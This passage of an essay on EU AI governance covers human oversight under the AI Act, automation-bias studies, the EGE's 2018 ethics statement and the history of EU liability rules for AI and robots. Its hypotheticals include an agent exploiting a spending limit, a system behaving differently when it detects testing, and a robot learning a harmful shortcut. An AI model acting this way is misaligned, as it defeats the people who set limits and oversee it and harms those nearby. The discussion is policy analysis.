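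None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the wording of Article 14.

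### How well people supervise machines

Article 14 works only if people can catch a machine's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU institutions handle personal data, says in a paper on automated decisions that oversight is effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm (EDPS, 2025). It lists several assumptions it considers wrong, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to decide, and that people and machines work better together.

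Experiments support these doubts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to assess its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

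The trial was small and used written cases, and no hospital would knowingly use a program that was wrong half the time. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but they might be harder to notice. The result is still directly relevant to Article 14, because the doctors had received the kind of training that should make them aware of automation bias, and many followed the wrong advice anyway.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced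 46 per cent.

Supervisors can also fail to correct unfair decisions. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and some participants added biases of their own. They saw individual cases, and discrimination is often visible only across many. A hospital would have the same difficulty with the program that underrates women, and is more likely to discover the bias from its records than from a nurse's impression of one patient.

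In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the human was better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

Oversight can add errors, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the triage program gives the wrong rating to 20 out of 1,000 patients. The nurse corrects half of these errors, but she also changes 3 per cent of the 980 correct ratings, which adds about 29 new errors and raises the total from 20 to 39. Her review might still be worthwhile if most of the errors she adds only mean that someone sees a doctor sooner than necessary, while the 10 she corrects are missed heart attacks. To judge this, the hospital has to know what each kind of error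 does to patients as well as how many errors there are.

These findings are stronger evidence against relying on a person to check individual decisions than against human-in-command. Managers can use the same kind of experiment to find out whether their nurses improve the ratings, and change the arrangement if the nurses do not. They have to measure the results, because having a supervisor does not show that supervision works.

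### Faster than people, or beyond their judgement

Approving each action becomes impractical when a machine takes many. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning says that an AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a single task. Checking 300 actions at 20 seconds each would take a person 100 minutes, and she would probably stop paying attention long before the end. The institute adds that reviewing none of the actions may be negligent in some contexts, and recommends limits on what a system may do alone.

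Setting such limits is a way of giving orders in advance. In January 2017, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute produced a principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. In the institute's article on the principle, one contributor gives the example of a robot that walks on legs. People let the robot decide where to put each foot, as long as this does not conflict with a higher-level command. People can keep this kind of control over a fast machine because they do not have to keep up with every step.

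Human-in-command requires people to choose the right limits. A hospital might let an agent place supply orders of up to €500 each without asking. If the agent places 400 orders of €450 in one night, it spends €180,000 without breaking the rule. The hospital can also limit total spending, but it has to think of that beforehand. A more capable agent may find more ways to do something unwanted within the rules.

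A system is harder to control when people cannot evaluate it. Under the University of York's guidance, human control requires time, knowledge and skills. The more a supervisor's knowledge comes from the system, the more important it is to establish that the system is reliable, because she cannot correct its errors without independent information.

People can sometimes judge a system by its results instead of its reasoning. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients recover. In the Verbond van Verzekeraars interview, Muller said that professional Go players studied the computer's moves after it beat them and became better players. They had time to study, the rules of Go never change, and a lost game hurts nobody. A triage program can also be judged by its results, since heart attacks soon show up in the records. The method is much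 weaker for a system whose mistakes take decades to appear or cannot be undone, or for one that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### The decision not to deploy

The best reply to these difficulties is that people in command do not have to use the system. They decide before it runs, as in the ethics review in the Parliament's Charter, so they can refuse it without understanding it or keeping up with it. Before a system operates, the University of York similarly requires sufficient confidence that it can be used safely. The EESC wanted policymakers, specialists in AI and safety, companies and civil society groups to agree on the safety requirements, so the company selling the system would not decide alone.

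The reply saves the principle but makes it much more demanding. If people must be in control at all times, human-in-command rules out using any system that nobody can control, however useful it would be. The EESC did not state this consequence.

A refusal also protects people only from what happens afterwards. Neither Article 14 nor the Charter's ethics review covers a powerful system that a developer is still training on its own computers, though the developer could already lose control of it at that stage. For such a system, the decision would have to come before the training or the first tests, when there is even less evidence about what it can do.

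Refusing to use AI is also harder when others use it. If a neighbouring hospital halves its waiting times with a triage program, a hospital that rejected the same program for lack of evidence will have to justify its longer waits to patients and funders. It might then adopt the program without having learned anything new about its safety. A common rule for all hospitals would remove this pressure, which is a reason to let legislators, rather than each buyer, decide whether to use AI.

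Finally, the option to refuse can disappear over time. The EESC warned that people who work with AI may lose key skills. A hospital that withdraws its triage program after one year can go back to its nurses' judgement. After fifteen years, many of those nurses will have retired, and their successors may never have assessed a waiting room without the program. The hospital would still have the right to switch it off, but doing so could be more dangerous for patients than leaving it on.

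## The European Group on Ethics' statement of March 2018

Nine months after the EESC asked for people to stay in command of machines, the EGE made a similar demand based on moral philosophy. Its 15 members published their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) in Brussels on 9 March 2018. Christiane Woopen, a German medical ethicist, chaired the group. Its rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher and the scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the institute called the statement the "cornerstone" of the AI guidelines the Commission was planning. Most of the group's other members had worked on medicine, genetics or health law, and none was an AI researcher.

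The group thought companies, engineering societies and governments were producing a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" on AI ethics. It feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to regions with lower standards. It asked the Commission to start a broad public process leading to a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, and offered nine principles as a first step.

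In November 2016 the Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee suggested that the EGE could help define ethical guidelines. The statement fits that suggestion, but the EGE did not mention the committee or say that anyone had asked it to write. It cited only the Legal Affairs Committee's report, as a response to the lack of a common European approach. The Commission assigned its new expert group to write the guidelines, and the EGE supplied material for them.

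### What autonomy means

In recital AA of its resolution, the Parliament had used "autonomy" as engineers do, for a machine's ability to act without outside control. The EGE used the word in its philosophical sense, the capacity of human persons "to legislate for themselves". An autonomous person chooses her own standards and goals in life. The group wrote that this typically involves self-awareness and acting on reasons and values. It concluded that only human beings can be autonomous in the ethical sense and that the term is "somewhat of a misnomer" for a machine. It therefore put "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever it wrote about technology.

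A robotic lawnmower, for example, chooses its own route around a flower bed, but it does not decide whether short grass is worth having, and it cannot come to believe that its owner should leave the lawn long for the bees.

Calling a system "autonomous" can also lead people to trust it too much. The EGE mentioned the first death in a car driving in "autonomous" mode, which happened in 2016. The car was a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required the driver to keep watching the road, and American investigators found that the driver had relied on it too much.

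The EGE wrote that no machine, "however advanced and sophisticated", can be autonomous in the original ethical sense. This was a safe description of the systems of 2018, but applying it to all future machines requires a reason why no machine could ever be self-aware, which the group did not give.

The EGE then inferred that machines cannot have the moral standing of a human person or inherit human dignity. But newborn babies and people with severe dementia cannot choose their own standards either, and they have full human dignity. The EGE itself treated dignity as inherent in being human under its first principle, so it needed a different reason for denying it to machines. It ruled out only the standing of a person, leaving open whether a machine that could suffer might have some lesser claim, as animals do.

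### Responsibility and the electronic person

The EGE used "moral responsibility" broadly, to include causing something, having to account for it, having to pay for damage, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a role. It wrote that such responsibility, "in whatever sense, cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology".

The group did not mention electronic persons, although it cited the report that proposed them. Its position nevertheless conflicts with the proposal, because the group held that the obligation to compensate cannot pass to a machine.

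A supporter of electronic personhood could reply that the status would transfer only a legal debt, and that companies owe damages without being self-aware. This is a good reply about money. But after a robot's fund has paid for a burnt workshop, people still have to explain why the robot was there and change its design to prevent another fire.

The EGE asked governments and international organisations to clarify "with whom liabilities lie" and called for effective ways of mitigating harm. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, the main alternatives to electronic personhood in paragraph 59 of the resolution, would meet that request. The group did not choose between fault and strict liability.

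The EGE also raised the opposite concern, that people might become moral "crumple zones", placed among machines just to absorb liability. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly protect the company that designed the system by taking the blame. Nine days after the EGE published its statement, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

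Keeping responsibility with humans is therefore fair only if they can influence what happens. Otherwise the law has to either hold someone responsible who could do nothing or hold no one responsible.

### Meaningful human control

The EGE's answer was meaningful human control, a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons. It credited the principle to Article 36, a British campaign group that had used the phrase since 2013 and is named after a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons. The word "meaningful" rules out control that is only formal. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on formally controls the launch, but she cannot judge whether the attack is justified if she knows nothing about the target.

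Governments discussed the idea in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The EGE wrote that a majority of the states in the treaty had endorsed a ban on weapons that require no meaningful human control. This overstated the agreement, because the talks work by consensus and had not produced a ban. The Civil Liberties Committee had also repeated a demand to ban fully autonomous weapons in its opinion, printed with the European Parliament's committee report. For armed drones, it wanted "ultimate control and responsibility" to lie with a human being.

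The EGE extended the principle beyond weapons. It argued that the software in weapons differs little from civilian software, and it saw broad agreement that human control was essential for driverless cars too. Under its principle of autonomy, people must be able to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions and actions to any of these technologies. They also need systems transparent and predictable enough for them to intervene or switch a system off when they think this morally required. The wording is close to the EESC's human-in-command, but the EGE justified human control by the need for someone to be morally responsible.

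The statement also considers the people a machine makes decisions about. According to the EGE, human dignity means that "meaningful human intervention and participation" must be possible in matters that concern human beings. By this standard, a warehouse can let a program route parcels by itself, but a city should not let a program fine drivers without the possibility of human intervention. The EGE's objection would remain even if the program made fewer mistakes than a clerk, because the objection is to treating people as objects or data. A city that wanted to cut its costs would find this requirement harder to meet than a demand for accuracy.

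The group did not define meaningful human control, but wrote that its nature and meaning now needed attention. In February 2018 its rapporteur, van den Hoven, and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio had published an account with two conditions, which the statement did not include. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. At least one person involved in designing or operating it must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. By this test, the engineers of an automatic train may have control without operating it, and a driver may lack control if she does not understand her car, even with both hands on the wheel.

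### The nine principles

The group based its nine principles on the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The second, autonomy, covers control and delegation. The other eight vary a good deal in how much practical difference they would make.

*Human dignity* limits how far algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge. It also requires legal limits on making people believe they are dealing with a human being when they are dealing with a machine. A bank could still use a chatbot to answer customers, but it would have to make clear that the chatbot was not a person.

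*Responsibility* means that people should develop and use AI only in ways that serve the global social and environmental good, as decided through democratic deliberation. The EGE also asked for a precautionary approach to misuse. Taken literally, the responsibility principle would require a public decision on whether a video game serves the global good, and no existing democratic process could make such decisions for the whole world.

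*Justice, equity and solidarity* covers biased data, which developers should detect and correct as early as possible, and fair access to AI and its benefits. The EGE also worried about insurance. For example, if one customer's medical care costs €500 a year and another's €5,500, an insurer that cannot tell them apart may charge each €3,000. If the insurer can predict their costs from their data, it can offer the first a much lower price, and the first then no longer helps cover the second's costs.

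The principle of *democracy* requires public debate on the main decisions about regulating AI, and education so that people can take part. Technology must not undermine the variety of political views or interfere with free expression. Under *rule of law and accountability*, people harmed by a system must have access to a court and to redress.

The principle of *security, safety, bodily and mental integrity* requires developers to test systems strictly before releasing them. The EESC had already distinguished the safety of a system's surroundings from the reliability of its program, and the EGE added emotional safety. For example, a care robot that never drops a patient could still distress him when the company takes it away. The group also called for special attention to AI with both civilian and military uses.

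On *data protection and privacy*, the EGE went beyond existing law. It wanted no system to run on personal data without informed consent, whereas EU law also allows other grounds, such as a legal obligation. It also suggested considering two new rights, the right to meaningful human contact and the right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The first might entitle an elderly man to see a human carer even if a robot could do all the physical work.

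The principle of *sustainability* is that people should preserve the conditions for life on Earth and a good environment for future generations. The group wanted policies that give priority to environmental protection, but it did not mention the electricity that AI uses.

The EGE also criticised the debate about the ethics of self-driving cars for focusing largely on trolley problems, thought experiments in which a car cannot avoid killing someone and its programming determines whom. The group thought this encouraged people to treat ethics as a calculation of lives lost and saved. It preferred to ask which earlier design decisions had led to the dilemma. For example, if a car approaches a school too fast to stop, the people who set its speed had a better chance to prevent a death than those who programmed how it reacts in the last half-second.

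### Superintelligence, self-improvement and loss of control

The EGE did not discuss whether AI might exceed human intelligence in general, and its statement does not use the terms "superintelligence" or "general intelligence". It did give examples of machines that excel at particular tasks. The EGE said it was impossible to understand exactly how AlphaGo had beaten the human champion, and that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, had gone from "completely ignorant about the rules of chess" to world champion level in four hours. This was partly wrong, because DeepMind had given AlphaZero the rules, and the program learned strategy by playing against itself.

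The group came closest to addressing self-improving systems when it wrote, in a single sentence, that Google Brain, one of Google's research teams, "develops AI that allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can". It did not discuss where that might lead. The program Google had described in 2017 searched for better neural network designs for tasks such as recognising images, but did not redesign itself.

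The EGE used these examples to argue that AI systems are hard to scrutinize, because people no longer program their actions step by step and the training data may be gone by the time someone wants to check it. Errors in that data then become part of the system.

In its remarks on control, the EGE described systems that perform tasks without people controlling them, and noted that many go into the world unsupervised and "may accomplish things which are not foreseen" by their designers or owners. It did not discuss a permanent loss of control, a machine that people try to stop and cannot, or human extinction.

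In its strongest sentence on the subject, the EGE wrote that deciding which values technology should serve and which final goals are worth pursuing "cannot be left to machines, no matter how powerful they are". In context, this is a moral rule about what people should do, and the group did not predict whether they would always be able to follow it. Its argument about autonomy does not settle this either, because a machine can be hard to stop even if it does not choose its own moral law. A computer worm, for example, has no self-awareness but can spread faster than anyone can remove it.

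The EGE's members had at least come across the wider debate, since they described the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles launched by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, as part of one of the leading initiatives in the field. Several of the principles concern superintelligence, catastrophic risks and systems that repeatedly improve themselves, but the EGE did not mention those. Its complaint about a "blind spot" in regulatory foresight referred to technologies likely to arrive in the next decade. It is unclear from the statement whether the members took the long-term danger seriously, dismissed it or thought it outside their task.

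### When the principles conflict

The philosopher Vincent Müller, who had surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom, called the statement "a promising outline" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Critics of AI ethics principles mostly discussed the many lists from these years together, but much of their criticism applies to the EGE's. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in 2019 that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and belong to a profession that can hold them to account, while AI developers have no equivalent. His argument is relevant to the EGE's statement because the group was made up largely of specialists in medical ethics and related fields.

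A more specific complaint is that general principles do not settle conflicts between them. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its hiring program discriminates against an ethnic minority. It should check under the justice principle, but to do so it needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. The privacy principle forbids using this information without their consent, which many may refuse to give. The EGE did not rank its principles. Its passage on self-driving cars raised the question of how conflicting values should be weighed in design, "and by whom", but did not answer it.

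The same difficulty arose in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which warned that correcting bias might conflict with protecting privacy and admitted that there was "no set way" to deal with tensions between principles. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that people who commented on the draft asked for more help. The experts added a section on trade-offs, which states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should develop or use the system in that form. Within that limit, the employer in the example still has to decide how much privacy to give up for a fairness check.

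Some commenters also feared that the draft would encourage "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt voluntary principles to avoid binding law. Smuha replied that ethics and law complement each other and that neither can replace the other. This criticism applies less to the EGE, which offered its principles partly to guide thinking about binding law and asked the Commission to investigate whether new legal instruments were needed.

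Van den Hoven later tried to make such values more concrete. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), he and Evgeni Aizenberg treated dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity as top-level requirements for a design process. They approached dignity through violations of it, such as humiliation, which includes losing control over how others represent you. An engineer can act on that more easily than on a general instruction to respect dignity, for example by letting people see and correct the profile a program has made of them.

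### How the expert group used the statement

On the day the EGE published its statement, the European Commission opened applications for the expert group. The Commission wrote in its press release that the group's guidelines would build on the statement. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, said the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply" to the question of what kind of society people want to live in.

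An EGE representative presented the statement at the expert group's first meeting in June 2018. According to Smuha, it was the group's first theoretical input, and the experts kept building on it. But they wanted to move from principles to instructions. The EGE had asked for transparency, for instance, and the expert group had to work out what a company should do to achieve it.

In its draft guidelines of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged the EGE's nine principles but adopted five from *AI4People*, a framework that Luciano Floridi and colleagues had published that year. Floridi and several of his co-authors also sat on the expert group. *AI4People* condenses the EGE's principles and 36 others into the same four principles of medical ethics that open the Parliament's code for robotics engineers. It then adds explicability, which combines being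 able to understand a system with knowing who is accountable for it. The final guidelines of April 2019 dropped the duty to do good and kept the other four principles.

Most of the EGE's content reappeared elsewhere in the guidelines. Dignity, democracy and the rule of law became part of their basis in fundamental rights. Safety, privacy and environmental protection went into the seven practical requirements, as did control, under human agency and oversight. The European Commission said in its formal response, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the guidelines built "in particular" on the EGE's work. That is fair for the underlying values, but the expert group took its list of principles from Floridi and his colleagues.

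The EGE had less success with its argument about language. One of the ten requirements in the experts' draft was "Governance of AI Autonomy", without quotation marks around the last word. The final version replaced this heading with one about human oversight. The draft had also included a passage on "artificial moral agents", machines that would make moral judgements and act on them on their own. No such machine could exist under the EGE's definition of autonomy, but Smuha reports that the experts were still arguing about whether to treat them as a risk in the last hour of their last meeting.

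## What became of the liability and personhood proposals

The Commission responded to the Parliament's interest in ethics with official guidelines within about two years. It took more than five years to propose the liability law the Parliament had requested, and it never proposed legal status for electronic persons.

### The Commission's reply

Carlos Moedas gave the first response in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, speaking for Věra Jourová, the commissioner for justice. The European Parliament's verbatim record in Polish, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), shows that he began his comments on liability with the laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and personal data. He agreed that complex digital technology made it "particularly difficult" to determine who was liable when something failed. He said the Commission was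 already consulting on this and evaluating the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and that it planned cross-border routes for testing connected cars. But he wanted broader consultation and an analysis of the Parliament's proposals before the Commission decided whether new legislation was necessary.

Moedas neither accepted nor refused the directive, and he did not mention the agency, the register or the legal status for robots in either of his speeches. Delvaux returned to legal status when she closed the debate. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the EPP, had tabled amendments against it because she thought it would release makers and owners from responsibility. Delvaux replied that she was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas scholars were already publishing in books. Parliament kept the clause in the vote the next day, so the Commission still had to deal with it.

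The Commission sent its formal reply (listed by Parltrack as SP(2017)310) on 16 May 2017, exactly three months after the vote and just within the agreed time. The National Law Review reported that the Commission announced initiatives that could affect the rules on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. The Commission did not propose a robotics directive within the agreed period, which in practice postponed the Parliament's main request.

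The EU never set up the agency. Since 2024 it has had an AI Office, but this is a department of the Commission and mainly supervises large general-purpose models, not robots. The EU did not create the register of robots either. The AI Act provides for a database of most of the high-risk systems it lists, but providers will register a product, not each machine they sell. Someone hit by a delivery robot could not use the database to find out who insured the robot. The Commission left the Charter's subject to the expert group that wrote the ethics guidelines.

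Even the Parliament's staff did little to promote electronic persons. *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a note for visitors to the Parliament's open days in May 2017, described the agency, the register, compulsory insurance, the compensation fund and the codes of conduct, but left out the legal status that had made the resolution famous.

### A strategy without electronic persons

On 25 April 2018 the Commission published its communication on AI, which did not mention electronic persons. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) suggests that the communication could be seen as a "blocking wall" to further discussion at EU level, at least for now. The open letter against electronic personhood had appeared earlier that month, but the Commission gave no sign that it had changed its plans in response.

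On liability, the Commission promised a report on gaps in the existing rules by mid-2019. In a statement issued the same day, *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted the lack of a clear commitment to update the rules. Two weeks later the Commission published its evaluation of the 1985 Directive. It considered the law broadly adequate, but admitted that the meaning of terms such as "product" and "defect" had become uncertain for digital technology. This was milder than the Parliament's view that the existing rules would fail.

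### The expert report of 2019

The Commission asked a group of experts, mostly academic lawyers, whether existing liability law suited AI and other new technologies. They published their report in November 2019. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* reported that the group considered legal personality for robots unnecessary and that the Commission might therefore "turn a deaf ear" to the Parliament.

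The experts argued that damage caused by even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks attributable to existing people or companies. Where it does not, they thought new rules for people or companies would work better than creating a new kind of legal person.

They also pointed out that an electronic person could compensate victims only if somebody gave it assets, and that these assets would in effect cap liability. Victims with larger losses would try to recover the rest from the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with the owners of a company that has no assets. After the workshop fire, for example, they would sue the manufacturer or operator for whatever the robot's fund could not pay, and the courts would have to decide when to allow such claims. If robots were to acquire their own assets, lawmakers would also have to settle how robots could own property and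 make contracts.

The experts limited this conclusion to liability. They took no position on whether company law might one day give an AI a role, such as a seat on a board.

Instead of electronic persons, the experts recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can cause significant harm in public places, such as driverless vehicles. They defined the operator as the person who both controls the risk and benefits from the operation. This could be the owner, who decides when and where a vehicle travels, or a company that continuously supplies its software and data. If there are several operators, the one with more control over the risk should pay. Producers should remain strictly liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as they still control updates. The experts also wanted technology to record what it does where appropriate, and the victim's case to be easier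 to prove if the recording is missing.

These recommendations addressed the problem the Parliament had raised, but without giving robots legal status. The law would specify who had to pay, so a victim would not need to find out whose decision had caused the accident.

### The Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020, the Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to request a regulation on civil liability for AI. It adopted its resolution on AI ethics the same day. The rapporteur for the liability request was Axel Voss, who had tried in 2016 to cut the references to loss of control and human survival from Delvaux's warning.

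This time the Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, reasoning that harm caused by AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It conceded that the opacity and autonomy of AI could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful action back to a specific human decision, which was the same difficulty it had used in 2017 to justify considering electronic persons. It now concluded that the law could solve this by holding liable those who create, maintain or control the risk. The preamble to the draft regulation attached to the resolution went further, stating that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

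The argument about tracing is sound when a person controls the risk and can pay, which was true of nearly every system in use in 2020. The Parliament wrote "nearly always" but did not discuss the few exceptions this allows.

Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance. They could not have avoided liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. If delivery robots had counted as high-risk, the operator in the workshop fire would have owed the mechanic her full €300,000 and the workshop owner his full €800,000. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault.

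In September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives instead of this regulation, one to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive and one to help people who had to prove fault.

### The AI Liability Directive

The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to connect fault to damage, without making anyone liable who was not already liable under national law. Suppose a delivery company ignores an instruction to have someone monitor its robots, and one knocks down a pedestrian. The pedestrian can show that the company was careless, but not that a supervisor would have changed what the robot did. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed this connection if it was reasonably likely, and the company could have tried to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

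The pedestrian would still have had to show that the company was careless. The proposal would therefore not have helped victims when a robot caused damage even though everyone had taken proper care, which was the case that had worried the Parliament in 2017. The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance, but put off the decision until a review five years after the directive took effect.

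In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so later that year. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the national governments. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told members of the Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country would have implemented it differently.

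She is right about directives, but her point supports a regulation, which applies directly in every country and which the Parliament had requested in 2020. The official reason is harder to judge. National governments had shown little enthusiasm, and the Parliament was divided. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative preparing the internal market committee's opinion, called the directive premature and unnecessary because the AI Act and the new product liability rules did not yet apply.

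Voss, who was leading the Legal Affairs Committee's work on the proposal, objected strongly. He had only just opened a consultation on it when the Commission announced the withdrawal. He blamed industry lobbying and warned that companies and victims would face 27 different national systems. The withdrawal coincided with a wider Commission effort to reduce regulation, but this does not prove that lobbyists caused it. His warning about national systems was fair, though the directive would have reduced the differences only in the rules on disclosure and proof of causation.

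Consumer and civil society groups also asked the Commission for new liability rules after the announcement. The loss matters most to people whose claims fall outside product liability. If a lending program unfairly rejects an applicant, she has suffered no injury or property damage, so she has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, or prove fault under national law.

### Software and learning in the new directive

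The replacement for the 1985 Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is a general law on defective products, with special provisions for digital ones, and does not treat robots as a separate category. It is closer to the "technologically neutral" legislation Moedas requested in 2017 than to the robotics directive the Parliament wanted.

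The 1985 Directive covers movable goods, and lawyers disputed whether software counted unless it came inside a physical product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet, so a program doesn't need the "minor physical support" that the Parliament had required of a smart robot. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the robot. Dechert's *Expanded Product Liability in Europe* advises companies selling in the EU to prepare for this broader liability.

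A court deciding whether a product is defective must now consider how the product's ability to learn after the sale affects its safety. The court must also consider the period after the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply software updates. The manufacturer can no longer argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

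The preamble to the directive states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This would count against a manufacturer who argued that a robot's harmful behaviour came from what it had experienced in a customer's home, not from its software. Preambles do not bind in the same way as the articles, but courts use them to interpret the law.

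### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds the technical records. William Fry's *The Future of Product Liability Under Revised EU Directive* describes how scientific and technical complexity made some claims hard to prove under Ireland's 1991 law. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of sensor data.

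The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use;
- the claimant still faces excessive difficulties of proof after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

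The last of these can also apply to the causal link. The court also presumes the link if the product was defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that all these presumptions are rebuttable, so the manufacturer can still win by proving the opposite.

Even under the 1985 Directive, victims could sometimes prove their case with circumstantial evidence. In a June 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts could find a defect and a causal link if such evidence was serious, specific and consistent, but could not treat particular facts as automatic proof. The new directive requires courts to presume a defect in certain situations, whereas previously much depended on how the judge weighed the evidence.

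### A robot that learns to take a shortcut

The household robot that knocked a woman over is a useful example for comparing the two directives. Suppose the robot learns that it finishes its work sooner if it passes close behind anyone standing at the kitchen counter, and it starts doing this five months after she bought it. In the seventh month it catches her heel and she falls, breaking her wrist and destroying her €300 glasses. The manufacturer has sent updates throughout.

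| | Directive of 1985 | Directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The broken wrist | She must prove the injury | Same |
| The €300 glasses | No claim, because the damage is below €500 | She can claim for them |
| The defect | She must prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Same, but refusal to disclose evidence, an obvious malfunction or technical complexity may lead the court to presume it |
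| The robot's records | National procedural law decides whether she can see them | The court can order disclosure once her claim is plausible |
| "It learned this after we sold it" | A possible defence, if the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale | No defence where the defect comes from software the manufacturer controls |
| "Nobody could have discovered the defect" | A defence, unless the member state has removed it | Still a defence in most countries, but it has to hold for the whole period of the manufacturer's control |

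Under the 1985 Directive, her best argument would be that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn to pass too close to people. If the court agreed, the manufacturer could no longer argue that the defect came later. But she would need an expert to explain how the robot learned, and the expert might need records that only the manufacturer had.

Under the new directive, a woman suing over a fall involving a household robot can start by describing the fall, showing that the robot had recently changed its route, and asking for its records. If the manufacturer defies a court order to hand them over, the court presumes a defect. If the records are too complex to prove anything conclusively, she may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing, for example, that someone in the household had covered the robot's distance sensor.

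The last row of the table matters most for machines that learn. If other customers had reported robots passing too close to them, the manufacturer could have discovered the problem before her accident, so its defence fails. If hers was the first robot to behave this way and no known test would have revealed the danger, the defence may succeed. The experts had recommended in 2019 that the defence be removed where a producer has to expect unforeseen developments, but the EU kept it and let member states depart from it under certain conditions.

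### National laws before the deadline

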